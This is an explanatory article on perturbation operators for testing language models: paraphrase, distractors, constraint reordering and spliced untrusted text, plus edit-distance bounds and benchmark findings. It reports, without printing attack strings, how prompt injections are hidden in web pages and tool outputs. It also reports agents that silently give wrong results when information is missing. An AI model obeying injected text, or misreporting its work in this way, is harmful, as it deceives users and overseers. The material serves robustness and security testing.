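# Perturbation operators for prompts and context: paraphrasing, distractors, reordered constraints and spliced untrusted text

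## What is a perturbation operator, and when does a changed prompt still pose the same task?

A perturbation operator is a rule that turns a prompt into a plausible variant of it. Testers apply these rules to see whether a large language model's behaviour changes when it should not. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, its score on a fixed list of questions overstates how far users can rely on it.

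A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its context is everything it reads before it answers. This can include a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user's message, attached documents, the output of tools such as a web search, and earlier turns of the conversation. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts.

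Users word the same request in many ways, which can give a model very different token sequences. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, argue that a dependable system should give the same answer to all of them, at least on questions of fact and mathematics. Much smaller differences can also matter. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a paper on a library of text edits, lists school science questions on which a model's answer went from right to wrong after a trivial edit. Doubling some of the spaces in one question lengthened it from seven tokens to nine. In another, writing "off" for "of" changed the answer even though the question stayed at twenty tokens. Tran picked these cases because the answer flipped, so they don't show how often that happens.

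### The parts of an operator

A tester specifies an operator by stating where it acts, what it changes, which settings it uses, and how the new output should relate to the old one.

Where an edit is made matters most for agents, which are language models that work in steps and act through tools. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, distinguish four inputs that an edit can target: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. Each of their edits changes one input and leaves the other three byte-for-byte identical, so if the agent then fails, a tester knows which input to look at.

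An operator's settings determine what a study measures. In *Brittlebench* (2026), by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, the default typo operator gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most people make, and the padding operator adds five characters at each end of the text. If another study reported results for "typos" at a tenth of that rate, the two sets of results would not be comparable. Random edits also need a seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that someone else can reproduce the exact text.

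The expected relation is what turns an edit into a test. The idea comes from software engineering, where it goes by the name of metamorphic testing. A tester may not know the square of some large number, but does know that *x* and −*x* must have the same one, and any program that returns two different results has a fault. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication: if an input relation holds between two texts, then an output relation must hold between the model's outputs. For a paraphrase, with *f* standing for the model:

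*x₂* is a paraphrase of *x₁* ⇒ *f*(*x₁*) = *f*(*x₂*)

This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it works on any amount of unlabelled text. However, a model can pass while being wrong both times. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4 and two open models from the same period, and in roughly 27% of them the relation held even though the original answer was wrong. For open-ended tasks, the equals sign should also be read more loosely, to mean that both outputs fall within the same set of acceptable answers.

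A perturbation can also be expected to change the output in a specified way. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) audits language models that grade other models' work. Sixteen of its operators are invariant, meaning that the verdict should stay the same after changes such as rewording the grading instructions or swapping the order of two candidate answers. Seven are directional, meaning that the verdict should change in a specified direction. One of these adds a requirement to the question but leaves the answer alone, so the answer no longer does everything the question asks and its grade should fall.

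A tester wants both kinds because a grader that gave every answer a seven would never flip under an invariant operator. The MAWILE results show something similar. On MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after only 2.4% to 2.8% of the harmless edits, against about 12% for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it detected only about half of the deliberate degradations, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected about two thirds. On grade-school mathematics, Gemma detected about one in ten. Hassell and colleagues also grade each unedited item several times, because a model can contradict itself with no edit at all. In one audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reordering the grading criteria flipped 15.9% of verdicts and repeating the grading without an edit flipped 4.0%, so only the difference between those figures reflects the effect of the reordering.

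Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, dates metamorphic testing to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. The CheckList method from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought it to language models as "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests. Two related tools also appeared in 2020. Contrast sets probe a model with small, targeted edits of test questions, and TextAttack automatically searches for edits that make a model fail.

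### One prompt under four operators

Take a short request with three constraints and an attached document.

> Using the attached notice, tell the residents of Mill Lane when their water will be off. Answer in one sentence, use the 24-hour clock, and name the day of the week.

The notice reads:

> Northfield Water will replace the main under Mill Lane on Tuesday 14 April. The supply will be off from 9 am to 3 pm. Bottled water will be available at the village hall.

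Any single sentence that gives Tuesday and the hours 09:00 to 15:00 is acceptable. For all four operators below, the expected relation is that the changed prompt should still produce an acceptable answer.

| Operator | Where it acts | Example of the change | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The request | "When will people on Mill Lane have no water? Check the attached notice. Reply in a single sentence, with the weekday and with times on the 24-hour clock." | The question, the street, all three constraints |
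| Distractor | The notice | Add: "The company looks after 1,200 kilometres of pipe in the county." | The request, every original sentence of the notice, the one correct answer |
| Reordered constraints | The request | "Name the day of the week, use the 24-hour clock, and answer in one sentence." | The wording of each constraint, and the notice |
| Splice of untrusted text | The notice | Add a reader's comment from the company's website: "Please bring your own bottles to the hall, and tell your neighbours." | The request, the rest of the notice, and who has the authority to instruct the model |

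Each of these operators can change the task in a different way. For example, a paraphrase that replaced "in one sentence" with "briefly" would change the task by allowing two-sentence answers.

A distractor is more likely to change the correct answer the more closely it resembles the question. A tester might add that the supply on Mill *Road* will be off on Thursday 16 April from 10 am to noon. This is a fair test that uses a hard negative, a distractor written to closely resemble the question without helping to answer it. But if the tester accidentally wrote "Lane" instead of "Road", the notice would announce a second interruption that a correct answer would have to mention.

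Reordering is safe only when no constraint depends on another. If the third constraint had been "put that time in bold", it could not move ahead of the second. Bhardwaj (2026) describes *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, which defines instruction reordering as a change that preserves content but alters priority. This implies that a reader might take the first item on a list as the most important. Bhardwaj still expects a well-designed agent to tolerate reordering, as it should tolerate a synonym, but to respond differently when an instruction is removed.

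The spliced comment is harmless, but it is phrased as a request from a stranger who has no authority to instruct the model. The model should answer the question and ignore the request. When an attacker writes the inserted text to make the model mistake it for an instruction, the splice becomes a prompt injection.

### How testers check that the task is the same

No single definition of sameness suits every test, because the same edit can be harmless in one task and not in another. Cho and colleagues give an example using synonyms. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer. But if the task is to score how positive a film review is, replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise the score.

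Romanou and colleagues treat an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the text still contains what a reader needs to reach it. That works well for exam-style questions, which have an answer key. Without a key, annotators have to compare the texts, and the best instructions for this come from *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study across several languages. Its validators, all native speakers, had to reject a paraphrase for a flipped negation, a changed number, a missing name or date, a change of modality (such as "may" for "must"), a reversed comparison, or a swapped subject and object. They could not reject one for differences in style or word order. They also marked whether each sentence sounded natural, which is the plausibility half of the check. An edit that no real user or document would contain tests a model on input it will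 never receive.

In practice most studies put several filters in a row, cheap ones first.

The easiest method is a rule about what the edit may change. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instructs its generator to preserve intent, constraints, numbers, entities and requirements exactly. Romanou and colleagues keep their typo operator away from equations. In the water notice, such rules would protect "Mill Lane", "24-hour" and "one". Faghih and colleagues also require some change in wording. They discard any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original, since a near copy tests very little.

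The next check is usually by a language model acting as judge. Faghih and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini both to write the paraphrases and to judge them, which is a weakness because a model may well overlook its own mistakes. They add a separate, smaller model that checks entailment in both directions, meaning that each version of the question must follow from the other. When people then reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, agreement that the two questions had exactly the same meaning ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. But if even 5% of the pairs in a test set differ in meaning, those pairs alone can add up to five percentage points to the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer changes.

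Romanou and colleagues report a much cleaner result. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by the four kinds of word-level edit most likely to do damage. It judged only five to be spoiled, so 99.8% kept what a reader needs. The five show that splitting up "greater than" can break the logic of a question, and that deleting "of" or "to" can blur how two quantities relate. The 99.8% may be too high, though. On a smaller sample, three experts and GPT-5 agreed 94% of the time. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no verdict, most of the disagreements must be questions that the experts thought spoiled and GPT-5 passed, and the true share of spoiled questions is probably a few per cent.

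Human annotation remains the reference point, but it has its own problems. The paper *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that 319 of 328 reworded agent instructions (97.3%) kept the task, with the remaining risk confined to word choice. The three annotators belonged to the authors' own research group, but they worked separately, and their instructions did not reveal which verdict would favour the dataset. When Romanou and colleagues had people rate their paraphrases, nearly every rating was a four or a five out of five, which makes it hard to tell careful raters from generous ones. So they added deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to see whether the raters would catch them.

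*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used several measures to check whether one set of reworded grading prompts still posed the same task, and the results depended on the measure. Embedding similarity, which compares lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each text, averaged 0.93, well above the customary threshold of 0.80. Three model judges gave averages between 79% and 84%. Human raters, asked whether two prompts required the same evaluation task, gave 76 out of 100. The scales differ, so the scores cannot simply be subtracted from one another. Still, embedding similarity was the easiest automatic measure to run and gave the most favorable result, so a study that reports it alone has not shown much about whether its prompts pose the same task.

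Without these checks, many apparent failures are false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 apparent failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults of the model. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that had changed too much or too little. In a question about Chile, for example, a misspelling operator turned "capital" into "apitpul". Rerunning the test does not weed out false alarms caused by bad edits, because the flawed text stays the same. Of these, 46% recurred in all ten runs, a higher share than among the real faults.

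### A catalogue of edits, and what its own test found

Until recently, each research group wrote its own operators. Tran's perturber library, released by IBM Research in October 2026, is an attempt to standardize them. It contains 68 perturbations in 11 families. Some change the surface of the text by adding typos, dropping words, substituting look-alike characters, altering spacing and layout, or putting quotation marks or blank lines at either end. Others use a language model to paraphrase the text, shift its register, or restate it with a double negative. One family rearranges the formal templates that specify the output format, and another puts a persona or a note of urgency before the request. The library also includes a control that returns the text unchanged.

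The library applies one perturbation per call, so combining two takes two calls, and their order matters. For example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but the reverse order does not. Edits that need no language model give identical output for the same text, settings and seed. Each entry also has a flag showing whether it is in scope, meaning that it is a natural, meaning-preserving change that a real user could produce. Eight entries are out of scope, including those that hide instructions in invisible characters. They stay in the library for defensive testing, but a study of ordinary robustness should use the flag to filter them out, because following a hidden instruction is a different kind of failure from making a mistake because of a typo.

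Tran then measured whether the edits keep the meaning, which many studies would have assumed. Llama-3.3-70B judged 313 pairs of texts. In-scope entries averaged a same-meaning rate of 0.67. Out-of-scope entries, which change the content and so serve as a negative control, averaged 0.15. The gap shows that the judge can tell the two groups apart, but 0.67 is low for edits selected for preserving meaning.

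Part of the shortfall is an artefact. Edits to layout, padding and equivalent spellings scored a perfect 1.00, while the family that rearranges output templates scored badly because only one or two of the test inputs were templates. Adding a persona also scored low, which is reasonable because it adds content to the message. The word-level family is more informative, because it contains the everyday typos and missing words that robustness studies rely on, and it scored only 0.74. Romanou and colleagues found 99.8% for four edits of this type. Their judge assessed whether the question still had the same answer, while Tran's assessed whether the text still meant the same thing, and a garbled sentence can easily keep the same answer without keeping the same meaning. The judges and texts also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the criterion explains.

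The perturber figures come from six input texts, which Tran acknowledges is enough to show that the method works but too few to rank the entries. The judge may also be unreliable. In one printed example, the original question asks for the capital of France. The rewritten version, cut short in print, begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge passed it as the same, though a "why" question can hardly be asking for the name of a city. The exercise does support measuring whether changed prompts still pose the same task. It uncovered two defects in the library's own code, and it gives a reason to distrust any flip rate reported without that check.

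### When the edit removes something the task needs

Suppose an operator deletes the second sentence of the water notice, which gives the hours. The request is worded as before, but the model can no longer honestly state the hours. This edit does not preserve meaning under the answer-key definition, and a model that still produced "09:00 to 15:00" would be guessing. The test is still useful if the tester changes the expected relation, so that the right behaviour is to notice that the hours are missing and ask for them.

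Xu and colleagues build this into AgentPerturb. They cross the four inputs described above with three types of damage (missing, redundant and incorrect information), which gives twelve families. For missing information, they attach a note to the task that credits the agent for requesting the lost item, which a simulated user then provides. The other two types keep the original scoring, so their edits may misspell numbers, dates, amounts and names but never change their values. A separate model then checks that each candidate changes only the intended input, keeps the same goal, leaves at least one route to the right result, and still runs. Candidates that fail any of these checks are sent back. An edit that changes which answer is correct counts as a mistake in the test, however realistic it looks.

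One of their cases comes from finance. The agent must calculate the value an acquisition adds, which is the buyer's valuation multiple minus the multiple paid for the target, times the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The edit removed the 17.1 from the notes the agent inherited. The agent could still have asked for the figure or looked it up in a slide deck it could access, where it appeared twice. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported the purchase price, 2,097 million dollars, as the value added.

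Across ten models, the twelve families together lowered scores by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and by 26.4% on Toolathlon, a set of office-software tasks. The drop varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. On Toolathlon, deleting information from the user's request lowered scores far more than any of the other eleven families. Each benchmark had 25 tasks, and each version of a task was run once, so some of the differences between models will be luck, but all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks.

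Xu and colleagues also read the 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task but failed on the altered one. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In one, it stated a problem plainly, then gave up without asking the user or going back to the source. Because these episodes include only one model's failures, they cannot show how often agents ask and recover.

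## How is the size of a change counted in tokens, and what does a limit on it rule out?

A tester has to state how much text an operator may change. A token-change bound sets the maximum number of tokens that may be added, removed or replaced. To apply the bound, the tester needs a measure of how far apart two texts are. The common measures give similar results for small rewordings but very different results when text is moved or made longer.

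### Counting the edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 for work on error-correcting codes, and many papers call it Levenshtein distance. The definition uses the smallest number because many series of edits turn one text into another, including deleting all of the first and inserting all of the second.

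The Wagner–Fischer algorithm finds this minimum by filling in a table. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* tokens of the old text and the first *j* tokens of the new one. Reducing *i* tokens to nothing takes *i* deletions, and building *j* tokens from nothing takes *j* insertions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other cell follows from three of its neighbours:

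*D*(*i*, *j*) = min { *D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

Here *c* is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution (or a match, which adds nothing to the count).

One constraint in the Mill Lane request was "Answer in one sentence". Suppose a paraphrase changes it to "Reply in a single sentence", and each word counts as one token.

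| | (start) | Reply | in | a | single | sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| in | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| one | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| sentence | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The path with the fewest edits starts at the top left. Replacing "Answer" with "Reply" adds 1, and "in" matches "in", which adds nothing. Replacing "one" with "a" brings the total to 2, inserting "single" brings it to 3, and "sentence" matches. The bottom right cell holds the edit distance, which is 3.

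Three edits are a large change to a four-word phrase but a small one to a long document, so most studies divide the number of edits by a length. The normalised edit distance uses the length of the longer text, which gives 3/5 = 0.6 here, and always lies between 0 and 1. The fraction of tokens changed uses the length of the original, which gives 3/4, or 75%.

That second figure can exceed 100%. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical prompts, uses it. One of its patient notes has 58 tokens, so changing "somewhat" to "fairly" changes 1.7% of it. Rewriting the same note in more expressive language took 222 edits, or 382.8% of the original, because the new text is much longer. The normalised distance for that rewrite must be between 0.79 and 1, since the new text has between 222 and 280 tokens. A full rewording of unchanged length could easily score as high,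 so the normalised figure doesn't show how much the note grew.

Jaccard distance compares the sets of distinct tokens in two texts. It equals 1 minus the fraction of all those tokens that appear in both texts. The two versions of the constraint contain seven distinct words between them and share two, "in" and "sentence", so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The measure ignores order and repetition, which makes it useful for sorting large collections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text planted to instruct language models. Together with two other sources, the search yielded about 15,400 confirmed cases. Many differed by only a word or two, such as "tiger" instead of "unicorn" in a request for a story. Grouping texts whose sets of content words overlapped by more than 0.75 reduced the collection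 to 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the cases.

All of these counts depend on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and different models use different tokenizers. One mistyped letter can turn one token into three, which counts as one substitution and two insertions. In an experiment with several models, Yang and colleagues therefore prepared a separate set of paraphrases for each model's tokenizer. A limit of five tokens is incomplete unless the tester also names the tokenizer.

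### Why one number does not suit all four operators

Deleting "not" from "Do not use the 12-hour clock" gives an edit distance of 1 but reverses the instruction. Swapping two adjacent ten-token sentences with no words in common takes 20 edits, because the shortest ways to do it are to replace all twenty tokens or to delete ten and insert them again on the other side. A limit of five edits would allow the deletion but rule out the swap, even though the swap may change nothing for the reader if neither sentence depends on the other.

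The same thing happens with the reordered Mill Lane request. Reversing the order of its three constraints takes 12 edits on 15 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so 80% of the tokens count as changed. But the Jaccard distance is 0, because both versions contain the same words.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use a line of Shakespeare to show that the number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" replaces one word and changes the meaning. Changing "Shall I compare thee" to "Am I gonna compare thee" takes two edits and keeps the meaning, though the result no longer sounds like Shakespeare. They therefore separate limits on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and how suspicious the text looks. A limit on edit distance only covers overlap.

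It makes more sense to give each operator a bound that fits what it does and a condition on what it must leave unchanged. The examples here are the earlier changes to the Mill Lane request and notice, counted in words.

| Operator | What to limit | What must also hold | Size in the Mill Lane example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Fraction of tokens replaced | The text passes a meaning check | 75% of "Answer in one sentence" |
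| Distractor | Tokens added | The original text stays intact | 11 words added to 33 |
| Reordered constraints | Pairs of constraints out of order | The wording of each constraint stays the same | 3 pairs of 3 |
| Splice of untrusted text | Length and position of the inserted span | Everything outside the span stays the same | 12 words, placed in the notice |

Limiting changes to a fraction of the tokens suits rewording because rewording spreads changes through the text, and their effect grows with their share. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by harmless paraphrases from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. The meaning check catches cases like the deleted "not", which no limit of this kind would exclude.

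*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes a program that uses such a limit when testing misinformation classifiers. The program asks a language model to reword a passage, then uses the Wagner–Fischer algorithm on tokens to split the rewording into separate changes that it can try one at a time. For instance, a model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This takes six edits on eleven words, which the program groups into three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". The program discards any change that affects more than two thirds of a passage or one third of the whole text.

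The program also discards changes that consist only of added or only of deleted tokens. These often come from a phrase that the language model moved, which the algorithm records as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Applying only one of these edits spoils the sentence. Edit distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so it overstates the size of a reordering.

Counting reversed pairs avoids this. A list of *n* constraints contains *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, and the tester counts how many have had their relative order reversed. Swapping two neighbouring constraints reverses one pair, however long the constraints are.

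For distractors, the edit distance can check that an operator has only inserted text. If so, the distance equals the difference in length between the two versions. The altered notice has 44 words instead of 33, so the distance should be 11. A larger distance would mean that the operator had also changed or removed part of the original, and the tester should throw the item out.

The spliced comment about bringing bottles to the village hall is 12 words long, one more than the distractor about the company's pipes, so the two changes are almost the same size by edit distance. But only the comment is phrased as a request, and a token count doesn't capture that difference. A tester can usefully limit the length of the inserted span and fix its position. For agents, the position may be a step in the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes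 tests on 20 scenarios that vary whether the same kind of injected text arrives in the output of the first tool the agent calls, the second, or a later one.

Some limits should be minimums. Faghih and colleagues' rule against near copies, for example, sets a smallest permitted change.

### How many variants a limit leaves

A bound also determines how many texts someone would have to try to be sure that none of them makes the model fail. Suppose a request has 20 words, each word has 4 acceptable synonyms, and an operator replaces exactly 5 words. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five words and 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to replace them:

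15,504 × 1,024 = 15,876,096

That is about 15.9 million variants of one short request. At one model call per second, trying them all would take 184 days. Including variants with fewer than five replacements adds only 1.3 million more.

Most of the restriction comes from the synonym list. If each of the five replacements could be any token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the same five-token limit would allow about 1.55 × 10²⁹ texts, nearly all of them gibberish. So a study that reports only how many tokens its operator may change omits the more important part of the bound, which is the set of allowed replacements.

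The other operators can leave far fewer variants. A tester with 100 vetted distractor sentences and four places to put one (before, between or after the three sentences of the notice) has 400 variants to run. Three constraints have only six possible orders. Ten constraints have 3,628,800, but only 54 of those have at most two pairs out of order, so a small team could run them all.

Splicing is at the other extreme. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, describe the injected text only by its length, and it doesn't have to resemble any original. Fifty free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible texts, which is too many to search by brute force. Random sampling would almost always produce texts that do nothing.

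Making small edits to attacks that already work is more practical, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that such a search stays close to its starting points. They conjecture, plausibly, that rewording can turn one attack into another that shares its strategy, but that small edits rarely produce an attack built on a different strategy. If they are right, a tester could run all 15.9 million synonym variants of one known injection and learn almost nothing about an injection that works in another way. They therefore group attacks into six classes by how they are built, so that a tester can sample from each class.

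### Can a distance stand in for a meaning check?

Edit distance takes very little compute, while checking meaning needs a judge, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning survived. Tran compared the two on the edits in the perturber library using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings agree. The correlation between normalised edit distance and the judge's same-meaning rate was −0.37, so larger edits tended to lose more meaning, but only loosely. Squaring the correlation shows that about 14% of the variation in one ranking goes with the other.

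Character-level edits, such as swapping in look-alike letters, illustrate the mismatch. Their median edit distance was only 0.13, compared with up to 0.52 for rewordings written by a model, but the judge gave them low scores for keeping the meaning. A person would usually still recognise the words, so the weak correlation may be partly due to errors by the judge.

Embedding similarity followed the judge more closely, with a correlation of 0.57 (about 32% when squared). Tran treats this as a reason not to pair it with the judge. If the judge passes an edit, the tester still wants to know whether the text changed much, and a measure that largely repeats the judge's verdict is poor evidence of that. Edit distance supplies this information because it is nearly independent of the verdict.

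This suggests limiting the amount of changed text by edit distance and checking meaning separately. A minimum embedding similarity can serve as a rough first filter for meaning, but with a correlation of 0.57, it will pass some edits that the judge would reject and reject some that the judge would pass. These correlations come from the same small sample as Tran's other figures. Tran doesn't propose a single threshold for all families of edits, since a typo and a paraphrase preserve meaning in different senses.

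Older work by Morris and colleagues suggests that results can depend heavily on the choice of similarity threshold. They examined two programs that fooled text classifiers by swapping in synonyms, using embeddings to keep each replacement close to the original word. When people rated on a five-point scale whether the altered texts kept their meaning, the averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that stood for "agree". The researchers then raised one program's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the reported successes had depended on edits that people would not have accepted. The classifiers predate today's language models, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the lesson about thresholds still applies.

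### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Researchers took the idea of a small-change limit from work on images, where a typical rule let an attacker alter each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The picture looked the same to a person, but a classifier might give it another label. Text has no exact equivalent, because a reader can see any word that changes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes string edit distance as the usual substitute when the aim was a change the eye would miss. As late as 2023, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* required any attack to be hard to notice and treated distance limits as an easier substitute for asking people.

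By then the requirement already had critics. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what actually constrains an attacker and found that it was seldom the need for an invisible change. They describe five degrees of freedom:

- changes that nobody can detect
- any change that preserves the content
- any input that looks genuine
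- any input that carries a required content
- any input at all

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, has to get past an automatic copyright filter while preserving the fight, but has no reason to hide the edit because the viewers are on the streamer's side and don't mind obvious cropping. Gilmer and colleagues do not reject every count limit. They cite work on spam detection that limited the number of changes and gave a realistic reason for doing so. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made a similar complaint about research on text and urged researchers to start from what real attackers want.

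Large language models further weakened the case for requiring changes to be small. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that an altered image had to stay close to the original because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, and there is no original for the prompt to stay close to. They describe prompt-injection attackers as unbounded too. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise observes that research on language models does not limit how far an attacker's input may be from an original.

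Instructions planted on the web support this view. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 cases in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and 80.6% of these were in content from the site's own operator, who can write as much as they like. About 70% of the instructions in the full collection were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as headers and comments in the code. This placement hid them from human readers, so they didn't need to be short or similar to the surrounding text.

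Another 1.8% of the Common Crawl cases were in comments and other user contributions. Someone who writes a comment may face a length limit and usually can't choose where on the page it appears. A bound on the length and position of the insertion therefore describes a real constraint on this attacker. The edit distance between the page with and without the comment adds no information to that bound.

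Rando and colleagues do, however, partly defend small-edit limits. They call the old image limits a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. If five synonyms are enough to make a system fail, an attacker who can write anything will not find it harder. They also consider the objection that researchers dropped such limits because they had moved on from toy problems to real security. They answer that a paper should state whether it aims to demonstrate a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a vulnerability can be worthwhile even when the problem is loosely defined. For scientific understanding they prefer narrow problems with exact definitions, partly because the narrow image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, which is a bad sign for broader problems.

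This settles most of the dispute, because the two sides want limits for different purposes. A limit of a few synonyms or typos models ordinary users reasonably well, as well as a spammer who must get one particular message through a filter. It poorly models someone who controls a web page that an agent will read, so a low failure rate under that limit is no evidence of safety against that person.

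### What a limit is still good for

A shared limit makes comparisons fair. Of the two synonym programs that Morris and colleagues examined, the one with the higher reported success rate accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the other required 0.75. The first program's advantage had appeared to come from better search, but when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, the second program's method had the higher success rate. Similarly, a typo that changes 2% of a prompt and a paraphrase that changes 50% should not be compared on flip rate alone.

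Limits on the number of attempts also help show whether an attack or a test is practical. Przybyła and colleagues estimated that social media platforms accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user, so they generally allowed their program 50 attempts per text. Earlier methods sometimes needed several thousand. A word-by-word search that works well with unlimited attempts may be useless to someone whose account the platform would block first. A tester can run every permitted variant when there are few enough, as with 54 orders of ten constraints, and run a sample otherwise.

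Some guarantees can't be stated without a limit on the size of the change. A certificate is a proof that a system's output stays the same for every change within a stated bound. Morris and colleagues mention a 2019 method that aimed to provide such proofs for changes within a given edit distance.

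## How far does rewording a prompt change a model's answers?

Rewording a prompt usually moves a model's average score by a few points at most. More individual answers change than the average shows, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out. How much of this reflects a flaw in the model depends on how the tester reworded the prompt, since each method can accidentally change the task in a different way.

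### Five ways to reword a prompt

Synonym substitution replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure. Tran's perturber library takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and picks the sense that fits the context. The older program TextFooler picks words with similar embeddings. Neither method guarantees that the replacement fits the sentence. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) shows TextFooler turning "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" into "Estimating the emotion of the given text". The result is no longer a command, and an emotion such as anger is not the same as a positive or negative sentiment.

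A syntactic paraphrase keeps the vocabulary and rearranges the sentence, for instance by moving a clause or switching between active and passive. Language models usually write these paraphrases. The main danger is moving a qualifier whose meaning depends on its position. "Bottled water will be available only at the village hall" means that no other place will have it, while "Only bottled water will be available at the village hall" means that the hall will have nothing else. Both sentences use the same set of words, so the Jaccard distance between them is 0.

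In free rewriting, a model may change anything as long as it keeps the meaning. The text sounds natural, but many things change at once. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* lists six ways its rewritten grading prompts turned out to differ, including how they introduced the grader's role, whether they gave commands or described the task, and how they laid out the criteria. If the grades change, a tester can't tell which difference caused it.

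A free rewrite can also solve part of the problem for the model being tested, even if the model writing it never sees the answer key. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 paraphrases written under that condition, with instructions to preserve every number. In one arithmetic problem, "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" became "the remaining 3", which gives away the subtraction. In another, "triple digits" became "above 99".

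A change of register alters the prompt's level of formality. The perturber library offers formal, casual, academic, legal and child-friendly versions. A casual rewrite of the Mill Lane request might say "maybe use the 24-hour clock", which turns a requirement into a suggestion. A version for children might replace a technical term with a vaguer one, which makes the task looser, or make a long question easier to follow, which can raise the score for reasons unrelated to robustness.

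Round-trip translation translates the text into another language and back. Tran notes that a more distant language causes more drift, so the choice of language controls how strong the paraphrase is. Meaning gets lost where the other language doesn't mark a distinction. Finnish, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a question about a man and a woman may refer to the wrong person after translation.

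Prompts written by people also need checking. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) screened a public collection of handwritten prompt templates. Some turned a sentence-completion task into topic classification. Another asked what kind of answer a question about the Eiffel Tower was looking for and accepted only the label "other location", which nobody could guess without seeing the list of labels. Sadrieh removed such templates because every model would fail on them and therefore seem sensitive to wording.

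### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues revised Brittlebench in October 2026. It applies four groups of changes to eight public benchmarks. Six of these are multiple-choice tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. The other two ask for short programs (HumanEval) and solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The groups are:

- word-level noise, such as typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words
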